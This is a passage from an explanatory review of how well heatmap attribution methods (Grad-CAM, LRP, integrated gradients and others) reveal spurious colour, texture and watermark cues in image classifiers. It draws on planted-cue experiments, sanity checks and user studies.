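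When the cue was unknown, guided backpropagation did worst. In the tag experiments, its maps for spurious and normal networks had similarities of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so their maps did differ between the two kinds of network. But an engineer with only one network has no normal one to compare it with, and nothing in a picture without a tag suggests that the network relies on one.

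Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a property that the user specifies with example pictures. When the user tested for each planted feature, the scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, looked alike for spurious and normal networks, so a user who didn't think to test for a tag would have found nothing wrong.

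Software that proposes concepts automatically may not solve this problem. One such method cuts pictures into segments and looks for ones that recur, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

A third kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For spurious networks, more of the top-ranked pictures contained the cue, whether it was the tag, the stripes or the blur. This was the study's only sign of success with blur. But the user has to choose a blurred test picture first, and then notice that the top-ranked pictures are blurred too.

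### Whether 200 people noticed

In the user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One randomly chosen group knew that the network might rely on a spurious cue, and the other was blinded to this. Participants saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training pictures or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

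| | Normal network, blinded | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, blinded | Spurious network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group to reject the spurious network had concept scores and knew about the possible cue. Heatmaps may still have had some effect, because blinded participants who used them gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, while those with only predictions gave it a 4. The study reports this difference as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so relying on such a rating to keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital would be risky.

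Knowing about the cue didn't lower the median rating for heatmaps. This fits the false-alarm scores, since a person who looks for heat on a tag can find it in the maps of both normal and spurious networks. However, ratings on a five-point scale are coarse, and about half of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, so experts who inspect many maps might do better.

### A network built to count colours

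Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that even a carefully planted cue doesn't show what a network learned. They trained a network on two pictures, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. It labelled both correctly, but further tests showed that it used only the shapes near the edge. An experimenter who expected heat on both shapes would wrongly fault a heatmap that marked only the one near the edge. The example is tiny, and the objection matters less for the bird experiment, where the heat could be anywhere in the region, than for Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps with the full outline of a cue.

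Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a network by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour among four coloured patches on a dark grey background. To detect a target colour (R, G, B) in a pixel (r, g, b), the network uses small units that output 1 if a channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel of (255, 128, 0) gives 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0, though a person couldn't tell the two colours apart. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, so every pixel of the winning colour is equally strong evidence for the label, every pixel of a competing colour is evidence against it, and the background is irrelevant.

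Each method had to reach an F1 score of 0.5. This score combines precision, the share of heat on the right pixels, with recall, the extent to which the right pixels received heat. The results depended heavily on the settings:

- **Integrated gradients** failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the background's exact grey, (20, 20, 20).
- **LIME** failed with one program for dividing the picture into patches and passed with two others. The best was SAM, a large neural network for finding the outlines of objects.
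- **Grad-CAM** passed for evidence in favour of the label, the only kind it shows, after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the correct map to allow for its coarse grid.
- **DeepSHAP**, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, marked the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour could count as evidence for and against the label.

The wrong signs are a particular problem for colour. A reader would use the sign on an orange patch to tell whether orange supported or opposed a label, but DeepSHAP could assign both positive and negative signs within that patch.

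The black baseline failed because the network contains channels that respond unpredictably to any colour it wasn't designed to handle. Zhang and colleagues added these channels to imitate how trained networks behave with unfamiliar pictures. Black activates them, even though it looks almost the same as the grey background to a person. Real networks don't have a single known background colour, so nobody can look up the right baseline for them.

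The same unpredictable channels also disrupt tests that score heatmaps by removing or restoring pixels. The test that restores pixels ranked eight methods, and the rank correlation with their ranking by the correct answers was only 0.02 with these channels and 0.42 without them. For the test that removes pixels, the correlation was 0.47 with the channels and 0.61 without them. Such tests should therefore be used with caution in place of a known right answer.

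AttributionLab has the purest colour cue of these experiments, and several methods pass its test. But the test only checks whether a method finds the right location, because the correct map doesn't show which colour determined the class.

### When the cue covers the whole picture

Zhou and colleagues require each alteration to affect only part of the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues chose cues with a definite location. They need this restriction so that each heatmap can be checked against a known location. If a blur covered the whole photograph, so would the effective region, and every heatmap would have an attribution percentage of 100%, even one made of random numbers. Under the similarity index, the correct heatmap would be uniform, which an untrained network could also produce.

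This restriction makes a global cue partly local. A hue shift inside a stripe has a border where the colours change, and a blurred background stops at the animal's outline. A heatmap method could respond to those borders without responding to the hue or the blur. The scores for hue and blur may therefore overestimate how well heatmaps would reveal a colour cast or a blurry lens, which affect the whole image. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that visually striking planted cues may inflate the scores of heatmap methods in general.

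Newer benchmarks include whole-picture cues, but they don't score whether a heatmap finds them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a matching background or a colour cast over the entire picture. The networks used the cast as a cue, since accuracy on test pictures with random casts dropped as the cast's link with the label in training became stronger. But the benchmark treats the item of clothing as the correct area for every heatmap. If a network used the tint on a shirt to detect the cast, its heatmap could put all the heat on the shirt and get a perfect score, even though the network relied on the wrong evidence.

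The main experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that that score can rise with little gain in accuracy. They trained networks to put their heat on the clothing, which raised the share of heat there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the planted link rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, mainly for the square and the matching background. It helped less with the colour cast, because cutting out the shirt doesn't remove its tint.

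Other recent work has planted cues of both kinds without filling this gap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds and colours them at random, so colour can't predict the label and the right answer is always an object. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise over entire skin and chest images, but does so to test a training method that stops networks from using it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) trains networks to give a chosen wrong label whenever a picture has a certain painted style. This plants a texture and colour cue over the whole image, but the benchmark is mainly for tools that generate pictures of what triggers a network.

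Without a correct region to compare against, researchers can still delete the hottest pixels and check whether the prediction changes more than with random deletions. This works poorly for cues that cover a large area. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier of leaf diseases, kept more of its confidence when the researchers deleted the hottest pixels than when they deleted pixels at random. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.356 and 0.340 for two heatmap methods and 0.225 for random order. The researchers attribute this to diseased texture covering the leaf, so plenty remains after a compact region is deleted. Random deletions probably also damage the texture across the whole leaf. For *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies trees by their bark, Grad-CAM scored 0.298, only slightly better than the 0.342 for random order.

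Detectors of AI-generated photographs are a harder case because the evidence is often a faint statistical trace across the whole image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen maps with random ones by deleting the areas they highlight. With a detector that missed almost all partly edited pictures, no map measurably outperformed random ones. With a better detector, twelve maps beat random on partly edited pictures and eight on fully generated ones, but no Grad-CAM variant was among them. A heatmap can therefore rank areas better than chance even when the evidence is spread across the image, although Kuturin and colleagues stress that this doesn't make it a faithful explanation.

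## Do heatmaps follow what the model learned, or what stands out in the picture?

Heatmaps were much better at revealing a planted watermark or tag than a planted blur, but watermarks and tags also stand out in the picture. A good score on such a cue could mean that the heatmap showed what the network used, or that it highlighted whatever was bright and sharp-edged. The same doubt applies to the example that did most to make heatmaps persuasive.

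### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately.

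LRP marked the horse and its rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's watermark there. Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

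Researchers call this kind of mistake a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was relying on his questioners' facial expressions.

Cutting and pasting the tag gave strong evidence that the classifier used it, and the heatmap suggested where to cut. The neural network's heatmap is a partial control, because it didn't centre on the tag. But the two classifiers had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show how LRP's heatmaps would differ for one design trained with and without an informative tag.

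A less famous finding from the same work is closer to the problem of colour. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the borders to make the photographs square. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing how the software added it strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels without noticing this, and found it only after software had grouped heatmaps with similar patterns. So people spotted a tag with text but missed an even blue border, although LRP had produced heatmaps for both.

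### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training collections, using a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text:

- **Informative:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Uninformative:** it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
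- **Absent:** no training picture has it.

They trained small convolutional networks of the same design on each collection. The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs. Each number is the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark in training | Tested with an informative watermark | Tested with an uninformative watermark | Tested without a watermark |
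|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Uninformative | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first row confirms that networks learned to use the watermark when it was informative, since they did much worse once it no longer indicated a dog. The networks in the second row had learned not to be misled by it.

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. Four were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. The fifth was deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation that also blocks negative gradients but doesn't check whether a unit was active. The score is the relative importance of the watermark's pixels:

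relative importance = (average heat per watermark pixel) / (average heat per pixel in the whole picture)

A score of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no hotter than the average pixel. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a score of 2 means it gets about 24% of the heat. The table gives the averages for cat photographs.

| Watermark in training | Watermark in test picture | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, epsilon rule | LRP, alpha-beta rule |
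|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Yes | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Uninformative | Yes | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Absent | Yes | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Informative | No | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Heat did not follow what the networks had learned. The watermark got the most heat in networks trained without it, and networks that had learned nothing useful from it gave it nearly as much heat as those in the first row. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, scored 1.79 on the same photographs.

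Across all three kinds of training, whether the test picture contained the watermark explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Training explained more, 8% to 31%, when the comparison included the networks that had never seen a watermark. But this difference would mislead someone looking for shortcuts, because the heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance in networks that couldn't have learned to use it. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

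### Influence on a score is not the same as a learned shortcut

A defender of heatmaps could reply that an attribution is supposed to show what affected one score, not what the network learned about a label. The watermark probably did affect the scores of networks trained without it. Their accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when it appeared on half of the pictures, and to 84.7% when it appeared mostly on dogs. Heat on the watermark could therefore correctly show that it disturbed the score.

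This reply is less convincing for networks trained with an uninformative watermark, which were about equally accurate in all three tests. These networks may still have used the watermark's pixels, for instance to correct for how it brightens the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues expected such use to produce more heat in these networks than in networks trained without a watermark, but they found less.

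Even if a heatmap correctly shows what influenced the network, a highlighted watermark isn't enough to conclude that the network has learned a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues could conclude this because they also edited the pictures.

### The same picture with its numbers reversed

The watermark is both bright and sharp-edged, so Clark and colleagues tested which property made the heatmaps highlight it. They reversed how brightness is stored, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures look the same to a person and have the same edges. Networks trained on the reversed numbers were about as accurate as the original networks, but several heatmaps changed direction.

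| | Effect of adding the watermark, normal storage | Effect of adding the watermark, reversed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | More heat | More heat |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | More heat | More heat |
| Integrated gradients | More heat | Less heat, or no visible change if training had no watermark |
| Gradient SHAP | More heat | Less heat |
| LRP, epsilon rule | More heat | Less heat |
| Edge filter | More heat | More heat |
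| The stored numbers themselves | Higher | Lower |

Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule behaved like the edge filter, while the other three methods mostly behaved like the stored numbers. The two versions of LRP therefore gave opposite results for the same watermark.

The reversal makes sense given how these methods use zero. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP compared each picture with an input of all zeros, which is black in normal storage and white in reversed storage. A pale watermark differs greatly from black but only slightly from white. The epsilon rule, which gives no relevance to an input of zero, behaves similarly. The experiment in effect changes the baseline for trained networks, like the change that moved the heat from the bright stripes to the dark ones in the toy example.

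### Dark animals and bright vehicles

Experiments with planted cues usually need a cue with a definite location. Clark and colleagues avoided this in a second study by measuring which channel of the picture received the heat. They converted 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation, which put the lightness of each pixel in a single channel. They then darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. For comparison, they made one collection in which darkening and brightening were equally common for both labels, and another in which all pictures had the same spread of lightness.

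Networks trained with informative lightness used it. They scored 96.8% when lightness remained informative and 64.3% when it didn't. Networks trained on the other two collections scored between 87.5% and 89.8% in every test.

The heat again did not reliably show this difference. For four of the five methods, the lightness channel's share of the heat rose when the test picture was brighter and fell when it was darker, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

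Suppose a network is equally sensitive to hue, saturation and lightness, with a gradient of 1 for each, and a pixel's hue and saturation are both 0.5. Under gradient × input, the lightness channel gets 25% of the heat if its value is 1/3 and 40% if it is 2/3, even though the network's sensitivity is the same in both cases.

This is a particular problem when darkness is the evidence. A network that has learned to associate dark pictures with animals should classify a dark photograph of a dog as an animal with especially high confidence. But a dark pixel has a lightness close to zero, so its lightness can receive little credit.

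Deconvolution was the exception. Its share of heat on lightness hardly changed with brightness when lightness was uninformative. When lightness was informative, the share was slightly higher for both darkened and brightened pictures than for normal ones, as it should be. Training also had some effect on the other methods, as the gap between dark and bright pictures was somewhat wider for networks that used lightness, especially with the alpha-beta rule.

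### How far these results reach

Neither study changed hue, which is distinct from lightness. A hue study that used this storage would have an extra problem, because hue is an angle and pure red usually has the value 0. With a baseline of zero, red would count as having no hue.

The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, and Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor the plain gradient. They used each method's default settings, arguing that tuning requires knowing the right answer in advance. All their scores use absolute values, and a signed map might separate an informative watermark from an uninformative one better than the 2% to 3% suggests.

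Three of the four researchers had already taken a position on the question. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argued that explanation methods in their current form are unfit for checking the quality of machine-learning systems. In an earlier benchmark from the group, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), popular methods often failed to do significantly better than edge detectors or random maps. Given this history, a replication by other researchers would be useful, but the central comparison is simple and the effect of the watermark is large.

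### Heatmaps of a network with scrambled weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar conclusion from a different experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layers closest to the output and working back towards the input. This erases what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

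Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised layers of the network, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of it was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the pixel values kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

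In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten zero looks like, but its integrated gradients map showed the digit's shape. Someone inspecting the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation is so stable. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. At each position, some filters respond to the patch of picture beneath them, and these are the filters that resemble the patch at least slightly. Guided backpropagation adds up the patterns of these filters, using only positive weights. The random differences between the filters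 average out and the resemblance remains, so the sum looks like the patch:

guided backpropagation map ≈ the picture itself

The result is the same for every class and becomes more exact as the number of filters grows. An ordinary gradient also includes negative weights, which cancel the resemblance and leave noise.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The first filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges probably drop out at the start, and later layers remove more of the background. This leaves a clean drawing of the picture's prominent structures, such as the tiger cat's stripes in the Guided Grad-CAM map. The drawing depends somewhat on the network but hardly at all on the label. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation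 map barely changed.

### The developers of LRP respond

Several of LRP's developers challenged the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They point out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map, so the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. When they covered the most highly marked parts of pictures with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the network much better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

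Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still discard the same information and the upper layers cannot recover it. In VGG-16, the surface of a lake, some skin and an area of grass had little relevance both before and after the upper layers were randomised. Uniform surfaces in general produced weaker responses in the layers left intact.

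This is a good answer to the claim that LRP ignores the network, and it means that failing the randomisation test isn't enough to dismiss a method. It is less convincing for colour. Little heat on a lake is correct if the network doesn't use the water, but their covering test couldn't reveal a mistake there, because blurring uniformly blue water doesn't change its colour.

The defence also applies less directly to the watermark study, in which Clark and colleagues trained complete networks instead of scrambling one network's upper layers. Separately trained networks may still learn similar edge filters in their first layers, which could explain some of the similarity between their heatmaps.

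### Two labels, nearly the same map

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, so its maps depend on the network's weights, but they depend less on the label. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made two heatmaps of each photograph, one for the network's first choice of label and one for its second. They then measured the overlap between the hottest 5% of pixels in each map. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%, and a method passed if its typical overlap was significantly below 50%.

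On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM failed this lenient test with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. With DenseNet-201, it passed when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolutional layer but failed when they used a later layer that rescales the feature maps. The study covers only Grad-CAM and related methods on convolutional networks. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) likewise conclude that heatmaps show too little about how classes relate to each other.

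A large overlap between the heatmaps for a classifier's first and second choices isn't always a mistake. The two choices are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the evidence for both may be on the same animal. If the breeds differ in coat colour, both maps could correctly mark the coat.

Williamson and colleagues propose a method, also called CASE, that removes the part of a label's gradient shared with three labels the network often confuses with it. CASE passed the test on all four networks. Removing the shared part helps when the evidence that distinguishes the labels is in a different place, such as an ear. When two labels depend on different colours of the same fur, moving the heat elsewhere could make the map more distinctive but less accurate.

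### A heartbeat in colour

If heatmaps respond to how a picture looks, redrawing the same data should change them. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, tested this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They drew each heartbeat once as a plain black line and once with colour under the part of the curve called the QT interval. An interval that is too long for the patient's heart rate can indicate a risk of a dangerous rhythm. The colours came from a medical chart that relates the interval to the heart rate.

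They trained one ResNet-18 on each version and tested both on people with epilepsy. The network trained with colour separated risky from safe heartbeats much better, scoring 0.903 compared with 0.719 for the other, where 0.5 is guessing.

The explanations also changed. Localisation measures how well the heat falls on the QT region, and stability measures how similar the map stays after a tiny change to the picture. These are the medians for the 125 risky heartbeats at the first visit.

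| | Localisation, plain | Localisation, coloured | Stability, plain | Stability, coloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.695 | 0.809 | 0.525 | 0.704 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.692 | 0.801 | 0.601 | 0.739 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.805 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.985 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| LRP | 0.825 | 0.736 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Seven of the eight methods, all except LRP, placed more heat on the QT region in the coloured version. But the coloured version's maps were no more faithful to the network when Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 heartbeats that both networks had classified correctly, and for three methods they were less faithful. The initial comparison had shown a large advantage for the coloured version, which the researchers attribute mostly to the coloured network's better detection of risky heartbeats.

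The study doesn't show that colour alone moved the heat. The researchers trained a separate network for each version, so both the picture and the network changed. The colours also contain the rule that determined the labels, so the second network could use them to classify the images. The coloured version fills an area that is nearly empty in the plain one, adding a large, conspicuous shape exactly where the localisation score measures heat. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest trying an arbitrary set of colours. A grey filling would be another useful control, because it would separate the effect of the shape from that of the colour.

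### Why plain colour and soft texture lose out

A preference for edges, bright pixels or both puts many colours and textures at a disadvantage. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the effect of edges for a very simple network with one 3 by 3 filter, whose responses pass through a ReLU and are then added up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions that include the pixel are active:

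gradient at a pixel = sum of the filter weights for the active positions

Across an evenly coloured area, all nine positions are active or all nine are inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. For a filter that detects contrast, with a weight of 8 in the centre and −1 in each of the eight surrounding cells, that gradient is 0. If all nine positions are active, the weights add up to 0, and if none is active, there is nothing to add. At the border, some positions are active and others aren't, so the weights don't cancel and the outline appears in the map.

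A filter that responds to colour itself, such as red minus green, can have a nonzero gradient inside the area. The map then shows an even patch, as it did for the toy colour classifier's orange disc. But in a trained network with many contrast detectors, the outline may receive heat from many filters and the interior from only a few.

Brightness can distort the map even without edges. Suppose a photograph of a fox contains dark brown fur (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and a white highlight (1, 1, 1), and the classifier scores red minus green. Each fur pixel adds 0.1 to the score and each highlight pixel adds nothing. But if the software uses gradient × input and adds up the absolute values across colour channels, a fur pixel gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and a highlight pixel gets 1 + 1 = 2. The highlight is four times as hot as the fur, although only the fur added to the score.

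Soft textures have too little contrast to stand out beside sharp edges. The edge filter in the watermark study gives every pixel a value of 2 for fine black and white stripes, but only 0.2 for stripes that alternate between brightness levels of 0.45 and 0.55. A network can rely on the faint stripes just as heavily, because later layers can amplify a weak response. But a heatmap that behaves like the edge filter would show them at a tenth of the strength, and a nearby watermark or sharp whisker would be much more prominent.

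## What do people conclude from heatmaps when colour or lighting matters?

A heatmap that underplays colour and soft texture does little harm if readers take this into account. Researchers test whether they do by showing people a network's heatmaps and asking them questions about the network.

### Predicting a network's answers about cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a VGG-16 network trained to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs. Participants saw 14 test photographs. For seven, they predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would detect a horse. They also listed two or three features they thought affected its output.

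Each test photograph came with 12 similar training pictures and the network's answers for them. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and in the other three reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw an LRP heatmap beside each example. Independently, half saw a bar chart of class scores, which made four groups. Nobody saw a heatmap of the test photograph itself.

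Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045, so a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if the heatmaps had no effect). That is less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The class scores had no significant effect, and neither aid changed how confident participants felt.

Even 60.7% is a poor result. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, so a person who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants also trusted the network too much, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%.

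### Fewer mentions of colour and background

The lists of features changed much more than the predictions did. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into two groups. One contained features a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs, a saddle, the animal's outline or the pattern of its fur. The other contained general attributes, such as colour, background, contrast, blur and lighting.

General attributes, which a heatmap can't highlight, made up 45.4% of the answers from people without heatmaps and 16.1% from people with them. For horses, people with heatmaps more often named the legs, outline, tail and belly, while people without them more often named colour and background.

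Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that a general attribute, such as brightness, belongs to the whole picture and can't be tied to individual pixels, so heatmaps usually don't highlight it. The maps might therefore lead people to underestimate such an attribute when it did influence the network, though they say it is unclear whether maps really draw attention away from it. They also mention the opposite risk, that people blame a picture's brightness out of habit when it hardly mattered.

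The argument is slightly wrong, because a colour can receive heat, as the toy orange disc did. It also doesn't explain why people mentioned the background less, since a heatmap can mark the background. Perhaps the maps showed more heat on the animals.

The way the study counted answers may also exaggerate the shift. Participants listed only two or three features per photograph, so someone who noticed heat on a horse's legs and tail had little room left to mention colour. They may have left it out without believing that the network ignores it. The researchers did ask which features the network ignored, but many participants misunderstood the question and the researchers dropped those answers.

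The type of heatmap probably mattered too. The researchers chose LRP over LIME partly because people in a pilot study liked how it traced the contours of objects. They used LRP's alpha-beta rule, which behaved much like an edge filter in the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues. That would help explain why people who saw these maps mentioned outlines more often.

The most important gap is that the researchers never established whether colour or lighting affected this network. They didn't test it on grey, recoloured or darkened photographs, so there is no correct list to compare with the participants' lists. Networks lost little accuracy when Burgert and colleagues removed colour from ordinary photographs in broad categories. If the same was true here, people who stopped mentioning colour were closer to the truth. Their slightly better predictions would fit that explanation, but the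 gain is too small to be strong evidence.

### Judging a classifier from three types of map

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether the type of heatmap makes a difference. In an online experiment, they randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

Each participant completed 12 rounds, each on a different ImageNet category. In each round, they saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that category's images a ResNet-50 classifies correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs the model would classify correctly.

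| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated the accuracy significantly better than both other groups. On single photographs, they were significantly better only than LIME users. All three groups did only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50% wrong judgements. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show that any of the maps helped.

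Grad-CAM's small lead may even be due to how the maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM heatmaps over a visible photograph, but the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps. All groups did, however, see the original photograph just above each map.

The groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction. Average satisfaction was close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, although people using the explanations were wrong about more than a third of the photographs. Automatic scores were also a poor guide to usefulness. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of seven scores, but its users did no better than the others.

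Which method works best also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) reports small surveys with 20 to 25 responses each. People saw four heatmaps of one animal photograph and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct label. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of nine methods, and 22.2% with integrated gradients. But Grad-CAM came last when people rated whether maps of the same bird species marked similar parts.

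None of these tasks included questions about colour or lighting. The results show that people find it hard to judge a classifier from heatmaps, but they don't show that global cues are the reason.

### Snow, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, looked more directly at why heatmaps help with some tasks and not others. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with two possible labels:

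- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Two plant families:** the leaves had similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** a standard ResNet-50 often confused the two species, and half of the pictures in the task were ones it had got wrong.

Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps of the parts of each picture that stand out visually, which software computed without the network. The table shows the average accuracy over the three tests for some of the methods.

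| | No map | Visual prominence | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points for huskies and wolves, but no method helped significantly with foxes. Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were less accurate or more complicated than the others, and neither explained the failure.

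Colin and colleagues then compared the areas the maps highlighted for the two labels in each task, using a measure that approximates how similar two pictures look to people. The more alike the areas looked, the less the heatmaps helped. They conclude that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it marks a fox's ears, a viewer still doesn't know whether a pointed tip or a broad base counts as evidence.

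The example is about shape, but colour raises the same problem, since a red fox has both smaller ears and a redder coat than a kit fox.

In the husky task, by contrast, heatmaps revealed the snow cue even though snow is recognisable mainly by its whiteness and texture. The snow lies outside the animal, so heat on the background pointed to it. People can therefore learn about a colour or texture cue from a heatmap if the cue occupies its own region of the image, but they have much more trouble when it shares that region with ears, a muzzle and an outline.

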